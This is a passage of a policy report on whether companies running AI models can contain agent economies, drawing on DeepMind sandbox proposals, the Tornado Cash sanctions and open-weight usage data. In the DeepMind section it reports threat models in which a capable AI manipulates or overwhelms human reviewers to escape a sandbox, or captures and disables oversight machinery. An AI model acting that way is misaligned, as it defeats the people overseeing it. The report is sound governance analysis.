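# Open-weight models, agent protocols and the limits of operator-based containment

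## The proposal to contain agent economies and what it asks of operators

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. Businesses and private users already give agents work with economic consequences, such as writing code, handling customer queries, checking in to flights and paying for goods. Some researchers expect agents to trade with one another on a large scale, and propose keeping the markets where this happens partly separate from the economy in which people earn and spend. The companies that run the models and agent platforms are the obvious candidates to enforce this boundary, because they can see what an agent is doing and cut it off. How well they could enforce it depends first on how many agents run on their systems.

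### The parts of an agent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report to the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), divides the loop into planning a step, taking it and observing the outcome. The model does the planning. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions, returns the results, and can hold an action back until a person approves it. Reid and colleagues call the added tools and memory the scaffold, but "harness" can cover both when discussing control. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial harnesses. OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code.

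An operator is a company that runs a model or an agent platform for others and can watch, limit or cut off its use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on overseeing agents, calls this company the deployer. Operators matter because they can see what goes into the system and what comes out, though some choose not to keep a record.

A closed model is available only through services that its developer controls or authorises, so every agent that uses it has an operator. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that these developers do not necessarily disclose their training data or methods, but nobody needs those to run the model. The same paper warns that organisations can lose a hosted model through decisions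 outside their control. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends open-weight models to governments because no vendor can withdraw them. This also makes agents that use these models harder to contain.

A self-hosted agent, whose model and harness both run on hardware that its user owns or rents, has no operator in this sense. Other agents are only partly self-hosted. By early 2024, people were using AutoGPT, a free harness, to send chains of requests to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4. OpenAI didn't control the harness, but it could see and refuse each request.

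Two open standards help agents work with outside systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to external tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it a task.

### The sandbox economy

In computing, a sandbox is a closed space for running programs that are not yet trusted. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, applies the term to markets. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. In one of its examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One assistant gives up some of its user's preferences in exchange for a currency made for agents, which it can spend on another request that matters more to that user.

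Sandbox economies differ in origin and permeability. People may build one intentionally, perhaps for safe experiments, or one may emerge because enough people have adopted agents. Permeability is how much the sandbox and the human economy affect each other. An economy that is both emergent and fully permeable amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think present trends lead towards something like this. They also reject a completely sealed sandbox as useless, because its agents could never buy or sell anything that people want. They prefer a deliberately designed sandbox with controlled links to the human economy. For example, a separate agent currency could partly insulate the two economies if rules and some human oversight governed its exchange for ordinary money.

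The main reason to insulate agent economies is the risk of contagion. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. Those programs were far simpler than current agents. In a permeable agent economy, a similar chain reaction could spread to ordinary businesses and households before anyone understood what was happening.

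The paper calls permeability a controllable design variable but also says it is "not under the control of any single actor". Both can be true if the control is collective. A company can tighten the rules for its own agents, but the economy as a whole stays permeable if its competitors keep theirs loose, and some of its customers may move to those competitors. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat insulation as a collective action problem, and they see the difficulty of coordinating as one reason a permeable economy is the default. This is a reason to doubt any plan that relies on the goodwill of one or two operators.

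Large agent markets mostly do not exist yet. Reid and colleagues, who spoke with companies in mid-2026, report that organisations mainly use agents for internal work that staff or software can check, or for narrow customer-facing tasks under strict limits. They rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. Payment systems for agents have developed faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. Agents are gaining access to the human economy before much of an agent economy exists, which is roughly the permeable default that Tomašev and colleagues feared.

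### Gateways, owners and havens

In a second DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025, revised May 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues treat the sandbox as a safety measure. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of limited agents. These agents would pass tasks to one another until the group could do what no member could do alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI would arrive as one powerful model from one developer. Tests of one model at a time would miss a patchwork. The researchers propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

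Insulation belongs to the first layer. The designers would define, monitor and gate every channel in or out. An agent that needs outside information would send its request through a gateway vetted in advance instead of browsing the web freely. Anything the agent produced that could affect the outside world, such as a payment, a message or running code, would wait until a person had verified it.

An agent could enter the market only if a central directory linked its cryptographic identifier, a digital mark that others cannot forge, to the verified legal identity of its owner. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create. Authorised overseers would need a reliable way to stop an agent, along with any work it had passed to others inside the sandbox.

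Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge what they call the leakage problem. The market has economic value only because it can affect the real world, and every channel that lets it do so is also a possible escape route. Human approval may not prevent escape, since a capable system might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. They also acknowledge that safety checks cost money and take time, so agents that undergo them may lose business to agents that do not. They propose a safety certificate for which buyers would pay extra. That should work for a bank or a hospital, but it gives much less protection against a buyer who wants a task done cheaply and does not care who checked the agent. Such a buyer also has a reason to leave the sandbox altogether.

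The proposal therefore depends heavily on its demand for "no safe havens". Tomašev and colleagues want international coordination to ensure that every agent market meets basic safety standards. But a private home where someone runs an open-weight model can be a haven just as a country can, because the directory and the gateways bind only the agents whose owners choose to enrol them.

The paper gives equal weight to the risks posed by the enforcers. Its scheme needs some central machinery, and it warns that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture that machinery and then disable it, bypass it or use it as a weapon. It also aims to prevent any single company that holds agents from gaining outsized power. A small number of operators would be easier to coordinate, which helps with the collective action problem, but an attacker or a government would also have fewer organisations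 to capture. The paper calls for ways to keep the governors accountable and does not claim to have found them. Its framework is for a future large-scale network, so present-day cases can test what the plan depends on, but not the plan as a whole.

### Open standards and closed gates

*Virtual Agent Economies* ends with recommendations, two of which are in tension. One is to develop open, universal standards so that agents from any provider can discover one another's capabilities, negotiate and transact. Tomašev and colleagues fear that without such standards there will be "walled gardens", in which agents work only inside one company's platform. The next recommendation is to build infrastructure for oversight and containment. AI overseers would watch the market continuously, freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction, and pass the hardest cases to people.

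A closed platform is bad for competition, but its operator can control which agents take part. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, which presents a simulated market for studying agent trade, describes the choice between closed platforms and open markets as a trade-off among security, openness, convenience and competition. The more easily any agent can reach any service, the less one company's refusal to help matters to a user.

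The two recommendations are compatible if the standards are open but membership is restricted. Agents could all use the same standards, while every service required credentials before dealing with them. Tomašev and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that regulators could revoke credentials and might even make transactions with unregistered agents illegal.

Their technical suggestions are harder to reconcile with that. They propose identifiers that an agent or its owner controls without any central authority. For temporary agents they mention a kind that requires no registration, and for valuable, long-lived agents they recommend another kind, partly because it resists censorship. A regulator could cancel a licence attached to such an identifier but could not delete the identifier itself, and the agent could still deal with anyone who did not ask to see a licence. *Distributional AGI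 Safety* favours control much more, with a central directory and verified owners, but its scheme also depends more heavily on whoever keeps the directory.

### The comparison with finance

Finance has long maintained a boundary through a limited number of institutions. The financial perimeter separates activities that need a licence and supervision from those that do not. In the UK, firms need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, to carry out activities inside the perimeter (HM Treasury, 2026). Government and Parliament decide where the perimeter lies.

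The arrangement covers both licensed firms and anyone who does licensed business without a licence. Licensed firms have known owners and keep records, and the regulator can demand information from them. The FCA's *Enforcement* page lists financial penalties, bans on individuals, public censure and prosecution among the regulator's powers, and it can also cancel a firm's permission to do business. *The general prohibition*, section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Breaching it is a crime that carries up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to the FCA's guidance in *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*.

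Like a bank, the operator of an AI model can keep logs, watch for suspicious behaviour, suspend an account and shut off a service. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that a deployer could pause an agent's unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. Operators already use some of these powers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam from Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers both typed prompts into ChatGPT and used an automated AI chatbot, and OpenAI banned their network of accounts.

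The comparison between operators and banks has limits. A bank that closes an account has a regulator and criminal law to back it up, whereas an operator can only end its own dealings with the customer, who may take the same work to another model. In a post about the same series of investigations, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. Each operator therefore sees only part of what its worst customers do.

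Operators are also less closely supervised. The FCA's perimeter report of March 2026 lists general-purpose language models as outside its perimeter, even though consumers increasingly ask them for help with money. A model that a firm deploys to give financial advice probably falls inside. The perimeter depends on the activity, and a general-purpose agent can move from one activity to another within a single task. The Treasury and the FCA agreed in April 2026 to study how AI affects the perimeter. The financial regulation that agent containment would copy also has trouble dealing with software that moves money without a licensed company running it.

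### Three versions of the claim

People who say that operators can hold the boundary may mean quite different things, and evidence against one version can leave another standing.

1. **Operators can stop every agent.** A single working agent beyond their reach is enough to refute this. *Visibility into AI Agents* already considered it unlikely in 2024 that deployers would account for all agent activity, since people can run downloadable systems on their own or rented hardware. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes a similar point about agents inside a company: a control system that covers only the agents it was told about covers "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one".
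2. **Operators can cover most agent activity.** This is a claim about shares. The 2024 paper judged that deployers probably accounted for a substantial fraction, because the most capable models were available only through them and because using a hosted service may be easier than running one's own. Either reason can weaken with time.
3. **Operators can cover the most capable agents.** This version tolerates any number of weak agents outside the boundary. It holds as long as the best models stay closed and their operators keep control of them.

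The right version depends on the harm. Any version weaker than the first leaves a gap for a determined criminal who needs only one agent. Flash-crash contagion depends more on volume, so the second version could give real protection if coverage is measured by money rather than by number of agents, because an operator might host most of the agents in a market but handle only a minority of the money.

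The third version may be the prudent minimum for dangers that come from a single very capable system, but it fits the DeepMind proposal badly. If general intelligence could emerge from many limited agents that trade skills, controlling the strongest individual models would not prevent it. An agent's capability also depends on more than its model. Reid and colleagues observe that better harnesses, including open-source ones, get more capability out of the models they run, so a ranking of models is only a rough guide to which agents matter.

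### Where a check can sit

Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for settings where agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure. No central party there has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all deployments, so any control has to come from separate checks, which can be put in four places.

The **model operator** sees each request to its model and each reply, and can refuse requests, record them or suspend access. It can do none of this when the user runs the weights privately. It can also miss what a user is doing when the user divides a task among several companies' models, because no company sees enough of the work to become suspicious.

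The harness or platform controls which tools the agent has and how fast it may act, and it can require a person's approval for risky steps. These controls apply whichever model the user chooses. A company that hosts the platform is also an operator and can enforce its rules, but a user who runs an open-source harness on their own machine can remove the controls.

The **compute supplier** sells or rents the hardware on which models run. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that suppliers could spot very large deployments by their resource use and ask the customer to prove that safeguards are in place. This could catch thousands of self-hosted agents in a rented data centre, though the supplier would first have to work out that the customer was running agents. It would miss a single agent on a home computer. The paper also warns that because a few suppliers dominate the market, monitoring their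 users would come close to monitoring much of society.

The **receiving site** is the website, service or business on which an agent tries to act. It is the one place where the agent's origin need not matter, because even a self-hosted agent needs a seller to buy a ticket. A bank or shop could turn away any agent without an identifier from an operator it trusts. Mastercard's system already lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a payment recognise that an agent made the purchase. An agent can avoid this kind of check by using a website as a person would, and the site must then tell software from people, or ask for proof of identity, without driving away its human customers. But if the most useful services admitted only agents from certified operators, *Visibility into AI Agents* warns, people would face strong pressure to use those operators, even if the companies recorded a great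 deal about them and the agents suited the work poorly.

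## Tornado Cash and the limits of licensing in finance

Regulators can enforce licensing rules in finance because a licensed activity normally has a firm behind it, with an address, records and something to lose. Tornado Cash is a service for concealing the movement of cryptocurrency, and no firm runs its central part. Its developers published a set of programs in 2019 and gave up control of the most important ones in 2020. In 2022, the US government tried to cut the service off with sanctions. The sanctions led to several court rulings and produced detailed data on what happens when a government pressures everyone around a program that nobody can switch off.

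### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Anyone can see the amount of each payment and the addresses that sent and received it. Addresses don't include names, but once someone connects an address to a person, that person's other payments become visible too. A mixer such as Tornado Cash hides the connection between one payment and the next.

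Tornado Cash hides the link between deposits and withdrawals using smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when a user sends them a transaction. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the main appeals ruling on the case, describes a user who pays 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, into a pool that takes only deposits of that size. The user receives a secret key and can later withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The user's privacy depends on other people's deposits. If nobody else has paid in, the connection is obvious, but if the pool holds a thousand deposits from different people, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching the withdrawal to the right one.

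Ethereum charges a fee for each withdrawal, and a user who sends ether to the new address to cover it might reveal the link to their original address. Third parties called relayers can pay the fee instead, in exchange for a share of the withdrawal. The developers also issued a token, TORN, whose holders can vote on some features and collect part of the relayers' payments.

Token holders cannot vote on Tornado Cash's pools. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed the developers' ability to change or delete the pools. Since then, anyone with an internet connection has been able to use them. North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen money, and one of the people who later sued the government had used them to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

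### Sanctions on a program

In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from dealing with it. According to the Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including about $560 million from three thefts that the announcement names. The Treasury also complained that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls". A bank could have responded to this criticism by screening its customers. Nobody could add screening to Tornado Cash's pools, although the developers could still change some of the services around them.

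Six users sued the Treasury Department and lost in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in August 2023 (*Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*, 2023). The judge accepted that Tornado Cash was an organisation and that the smart contracts were its property, and compared the contracts to a vending machine, which serves as a standing offer to anyone who puts in money.

The appeals court reversed this in November 2024. The sanctions rested on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out, which nobody can do with the pools. Unlike the owner of a vending machine, who can unplug it, the developers could not shut these programs off, even to stop North Korea from using them. Willett also rejected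 Treasury's argument that the pools were contracts or services, because there was no second party to agree to a contract and no human effort in providing a service. The court also noted that the sanctions did not prevent the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

The ruling covers only programs that nobody can change, and Willett left it to Congress to update the law. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, notes that many similar projects keep some control over their services and so might not benefit. This gives developers who fear sanctions a reason to give up the ability to shut their services down.

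OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The removal covered the website, the adjustable programs and the pools, but one of the developers, Roman Semenov, remained under sanctions. The users who had sued argued that the removal was not enough, because Treasury might reimpose the sanctions. *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (Keely, 2025) reports that a Texas judge then permanently barred the department from enforcing them. Thieves still use the mixer. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that the hacker began moving tens of millions of dollars through it in November 2026.

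### What happened to its use

The pools kept running under the sanctions, but far fewer people used them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined deposits to and withdrawals from the active ether pools between January 2020 and December 2023. Average weekly transactions fell by 72% after the sanctions. Deposits fell from about 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The weekly number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three-quarters.

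Investors reacted just as strongly to the sanctions. The total value of TORN fell by about 60% within days, and its price had not recovered by the end of 2023. In May 2023, an attacker seized control of the token holders' votes and could have made the token worthless. Its price fell by 40% but then recovered from that drop.

Two changes made the mixer harder to use. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, which removed the simplest way to reach the pools, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. Brownworth and colleagues think both changes contributed to the fall, but they did not measure either effect separately from the fear of breaking the law.

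The study also could not identify the users, so the 72% drop does not measure a fall in crime. Criminal use may well have fallen by much less than total use, because law-abiding Americans had the most reason to leave, while the North Korean hackers were already under sanctions and had little new to fear. The criminals who stayed did, however, have fewer new deposits to hide among.

The evidence from the pools' balances is more mixed. After a rush of withdrawals, deposits built up again, and the three pools for smaller sums held more on average after the sanctions than before. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the mixer remained viable, but their figures support this better for small sums than for large ones. The average balance of the 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money, fell by about 4,300 ether, while the other three together gained only about 2,400. The "before" average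 also includes 2020, when the service was young, which makes it fairly easy to exceed.

### Who processed the payments

An Ethereum payment takes effect only when it becomes part of a block, a batch of transactions added to the ledger. Specialist companies and individuals called builders assemble the blocks. Each time, a randomly selected proposer picks one of the blocks on offer and collects a fee from its builder. About 7,500 computers keep copies of the ledger. In principle, any builder, proposer or operator of one of these computers could refuse to handle the mixer's transactions.

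Brownworth and colleagues called a party "cooperative" if it did not help process Tornado Cash transactions. They avoided the word "compliant" because they could not tell which parties were American and therefore had to obey the sanctions.

Twelve builders assembled about 79% of the blocks in the study. In the first year they did little to obstruct the mixer, and the share of blocks containing its transactions rose. The district court ruled for Treasury on 17 August 2023, and by the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun excluding the mixer's transactions. Among the builders studied, Titan Builder assembled nearly all the blocks that contained them from then until early December, although it built only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that year.

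Brownworth and colleagues estimate that the ruling reduced the share of blocks with mixer transactions by 0.18 percentage points, though the result is only weakly significant. When they excluded Titan and Faith Builder, two builders that still accepted these transactions, the estimated fall was 0.79 points. The transactions that most builders refused had largely moved to the few that accepted them. Earlier research cited in the study found that builders' refusals delayed the mixer's transactions by only seconds.

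Brownworth and colleagues call Ethereum's resistance to censorship "fragile" because it relied so heavily on one builder. That is fair, since a government able to compel Titan could have blocked most of the traffic. But anyone can become a builder, and the study also mentions much smaller ones that might have carried the traffic instead, so a rule that depends on every processor refusing must bind even the least willing.

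The proposers behaved differently from the builders. The two largest, which together accounted for about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with mixer transactions throughout, while some others never did. Proposers cannot see a block's contents before choosing it, but they know who built it, so they could in practice avoid the mixer. Those who accepted blocks with mixer transactions did not seem to do so for money, because these blocks paid fees 15 to 23% lower. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a later post by two of the researchers, suggests that large participants who value openness for its own sake help to keep the network open.

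The fee comparison does not quite prove this, because it uses average fees across different blocks, while a proposer chooses among the offers available at one moment. A block from Titan could pay less than the average and still be the best offer. Some proposers may also have believed that the sanctions did not apply to them. The study found no effort to reject the blocks at the last stage, among the computers that keep the ledger.

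### Developers and the duties of a publisher

The developers were easier to act against than the pools. Dutch authorities arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, on money-laundering charges in August 2022, and a year later US prosecutors charged Semenov and Roman Storm. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the claim that Storm should have registered the business, and argued instead that it had knowingly moved criminal money. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The prosecutions did not affect the pools, though they might discourage other developers.

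Some lawyers and campaigners think that these prosecutions confuse writing software with running a business. In *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen*, Norris, Wenthold and colleagues (2026) represent a Texas programmer who has written a cryptocurrency program called Pharos and fears prison if he publishes it. They argue that the constitution arguably protects publication, and that prosecutors have stretched the law on unlicensed money transmission to cover people who only publish code. A district court dismissed Lewellen's case in March 2026 because it saw no substantial threat of prosecution. Norris and colleagues reply that the government's more lenient guidance is not binding, and that the government continues to bring such prosecutions. Their July 2026 brief is about whether Lewellen may sue at all, so winning the appeal would not settle whether publishing code can make someone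 a money transmitter.

The argument is persuasive because an operator can meet its duties only if it has some control over its customers. A bank can check who they are, refuse a payment or freeze an account. Someone who has published a program and never holds the users' money can do none of these, so imposing a bank's duties on that person would amount to a ban on publishing the program. The DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* takes a similar view and praises the delisting for its attention to how decentralised software works.

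The argument fits Lewellen better than it fits the developers of Tornado Cash, who continued to build services around the pools after 2020, including the adjustable registry through which relayers' payments reached token holders. They had also once controlled the pools and chose to give up that control. If a publisher owes nothing because it cannot intervene, developers can escape their duties by making intervention impossible. One answer is to judge developers on what they knew and decided before they gave up control, and not hold them to duties they can no longer carry out. This would still discourage some harmless projects, because a developer often cannot predict who will use a program.

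### The comparison with a downloaded model

The US government could not shut down Tornado Cash's pools, even though it could use banks, licensing and criminal law. The developer of an open-weight model also loses control of it once others have downloaded the weights, and prosecuting the developer would not delete their copies. In this respect, the finance comparison supports sceptics of operator-based containment.

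But the government had advantages that it would lack against a private copy of a model. The pools exist on one public ledger, and every use of them has to pass through a builder and a proposer. Someone can run a model on their own computer without anyone's permission. The nearest equivalent to a builder is a compute supplier, and a user with suitable hardware at home does not need one.

The ledger also let exchanges recognise payments from the listed addresses and researchers count deposits week by week. Nobody could do a similar study of a downloaded model. Download counts would not show how many copies were running or what they were being used for, and people can pass copies to one another. A government that restricted a model might never know whether its use had fallen by 72% or the restrictions had failed.

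Mixers are also unusually vulnerable to losing users, because each departure leaves the remaining users with less anonymity. A downloaded model works equally well however many other people use it, so scaring off most of its users would not weaken the agents run by the rest.

Developers are a more useful target for AI than they were for Tornado Cash, as long as enough of them are within reach of governments that want to act. A mixer finished in 2020 can still do the same job in 2026, while a model of that age is far behind current ones. Pressure on developers does nothing about the copies already in circulation, but it could affect whether there are better models to download next year.

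A receiving site can still refuse users of either kind of software. For a thief who wants dollars, that site is usually an exchange. This check is weaker when an agent's work involves no other party. A self-hosted agent can finish writing malicious code for its owner before any business has a chance to refuse it. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency could also avoid banks, although its payments, unlike its reasoning, would leave a public record.

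## The 2025 AI Agent Index and how few companies stand behind widely used agents

Unlike Tornado Cash's pools, which no company ran or could close, most well-known AI agents have a company behind them, and often a second company that supplies the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on closed models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In principle, those three companies could cut off almost every agent on the list. This is the best evidence that a few operators could contain an agent economy.

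### How the Index chose its agents

Staufer and colleagues used AI models to search for candidates, compared the results with existing lists and considered 95 products. To qualify, an agent had to pursue a broad goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to meet at least one threshold for importance, such as 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be a public, general-purpose product usable without programming expertise.

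Twelve of the 30 agents are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code. Five work mainly by operating a browser or a device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses automate office work, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, including which model it used, how a user could stop it and how its developer had tested it. They relied on public information and letters from developers and did not test the agents themselves. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

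### Few suppliers and little public evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own models, and most of the other developers depend on one or more of the three. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, supports only OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could stop those agents even though HubSpot owns the product. "Nearly all" slightly overstates how many agents depend on these three companies. Companies incorporated in China make five of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues note that Chinese developers run their own models. If those five agents use only their developers' own models, the three American companies' models support at most 25.

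Nine of the 13 business platforms let customers choose among models from different suppliers. If Anthropic refused a customer on one of these platforms, the customer might select a GPT model instead. The company that runs the platform would be better placed to enforce a rule. This is true for most of the products, because 23 are fully closed and only seven have an open-source harness or framework. Twenty support the open standard MCP, and six support A2A.

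It is much harder to tell whether the companies use their power well. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one. The business platforms had no information in 66% of their fields, although many of the agents built on them start automatically and run without anyone watching.

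The developers of 25 of the 30 agents in the Index disclosed no internal safety results. Some may have tested their agents thoroughly and published nothing, so an empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. But a regulator who wanted to rely on operators would need to know what they check. The Index is therefore much stronger evidence that a few companies could enforce a boundary than that they do.

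### What a list of popular products leaves out

The Index's selection rules exclude many of the agents that are least likely to have an operator. People who self-host agents often assemble them from parts, which takes expertise that products in the Index must not require. The rules also exclude agents that companies build for internal use and agents for a single field, such as GitHub Copilot for coding. A popular product could have run on an open-weight model and most did not, so the finding about models isn't circular, but it can't be extended to all agents. The finding also counts every product equally, regardless of how many users it has.

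The Index's cut-off date also affected its coverage, since the open-source harness OpenClaw became famous only weeks later. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Its *AI Model Rankings* from about April 2026 lists OpenClaw first among applications that agreed to tracking, with 822 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The coding agent Kilo Code followed with 302 billion and Claude Code with 166 billion. These figures understate the use of Claude Code, which normally connects to Anthropic directly, but they show that OpenClaw and Kilo Code were heavily used, and neither was among the Index's 95 candidates.

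### Open-weight models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's traffic gives a very different picture of who supplies the models. In *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models handled about a third of tokens in late 2025, and described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium. The share then rose well above that level. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put it at 69.1% in a single week around the start of June, counting only tokens from models that the data named. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the share rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later.

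In early December, a DeepSeek model ranked first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. That was about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-ranked model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

These figures cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, so they do not show that open-weight models handle three-quarters of all AI use. OpenRouter attracts developers who can compare prices daily and send each request to the cheapest model that is good enough. Its data excludes use of the ChatGPT app and use under direct contracts with Anthropic. OpenRouter says that it "isn't the whole market", and Tunguz wrote in June that open models were still a fraction of overall use.

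Tokens are also an odd unit for counting agents. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at each step, so the model processes the same material many times. In October the average request from an account key with agent-like usage carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a key with human-like usage. Agent-like keys accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests. A cheap model rereading a large set of files overnight can therefore use more tokens than thousands of short tasks that may be more important.

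More importantly for containment, an open-weight model on OpenRouter still has an operator. OpenRouter passes each request to a company that hosts the model, and either could refuse it. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the exclusive power to refuse requests. The number of hosting companies on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 over the year, and several often compete to serve the same model, so a user rejected by one host can try another. Getting 131 hosts to follow a common rule would be much harder than getting three developers to do so. OpenRouter's figures also leave out agents that run entirely on their owners' hardware.

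### What businesses use and pay for

Closed models still earn most of the money. On OpenRouter they received nearly three-quarters of spending even as their share of tokens shrank. The gap is wider at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and runs a gateway that routes requests from its customers' products to AI models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July open-weight models handled 36% of tokens on the gateway but received 8.6% of spending. Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens, and the four largest frontier developers together received 89% of spending.

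Those shares have been changing quickly. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 56% of Vercel's tokens and 14% of estimated spending in August. Their share of tokens had passed 70% by October, according to heise online (2026). A few heavy users can account for much of a token share. In June, when open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

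Large organisations have been slower to change, but they are moving in the same direction. The data company Databricks publishes an index based on its own gateway, which covers more than 10,000 organisations according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that the open-weight share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Closed models therefore still handled more than two-thirds of this traffic, while they handled about a quarter of OpenRouter's.

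The spending figures are estimates because Vercel and Databricks both multiply tokens by list prices, which may differ from the prices large customers negotiate. Vercel also counts only four open-weight developers, so it probably understates the open-weight share a little.

### Which share matters for which claim

The Index's product count helps test whether operators can cover most agent activity, but only for the ready-made agents that ordinary customers and businesses buy. Token shares, which measure volume, suggest that the three big American model developers no longer cover most activity among software developers who shop around, although hosting companies might cover much of the rest if they cooperated.

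Spending is better evidence on whether operators can cover the most capable agents. Customers who pay several times as much for a closed model presumably think it can do something a cheaper one cannot. That advantage may be brief, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models only about four months behind closed ones. Spending on models is also a poor measure of the money that agents handle. An agent that costs a few cents to run could pay invoices worth millions, so Anthropic's 65% of Vercel's spending does not mean that its models control 65% of the transactions in any market.

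None of these shares measures the harmful activity that a boundary is supposed to stop. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of requests and relied on topic labels, such as programming, roleplay and translation, that OpenRouter assigned to about 0.25% of traffic. A request to write malicious code could be labeled as ordinary programming. Harmful activity may also be spread across models differently from other use, because someone who expects a refusal has a reason to start with a model that nobody monitors. The claim that operators can stop every agent does not depend on market shares.

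### Why substitution can outweigh market share

Even a reliable figure for harmful activity would show only where the activity starts. When an operator blocks a user, the user may give up or continue elsewhere. This report calls the second outcome substitution, and a simple formula shows how much it matters.

Let *u* be the share of prohibited activity that starts on operators who cooperate in blocking it, and let *r* be the share of blocked activity that moves to a model, host or service that allows it. Activity that starts elsewhere, 1 − *u*, continues untouched. Of the blocked activity, *u* × *r* continues in a new place. The share that remains is therefore:

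(1 − *u*) + *u* × *r*

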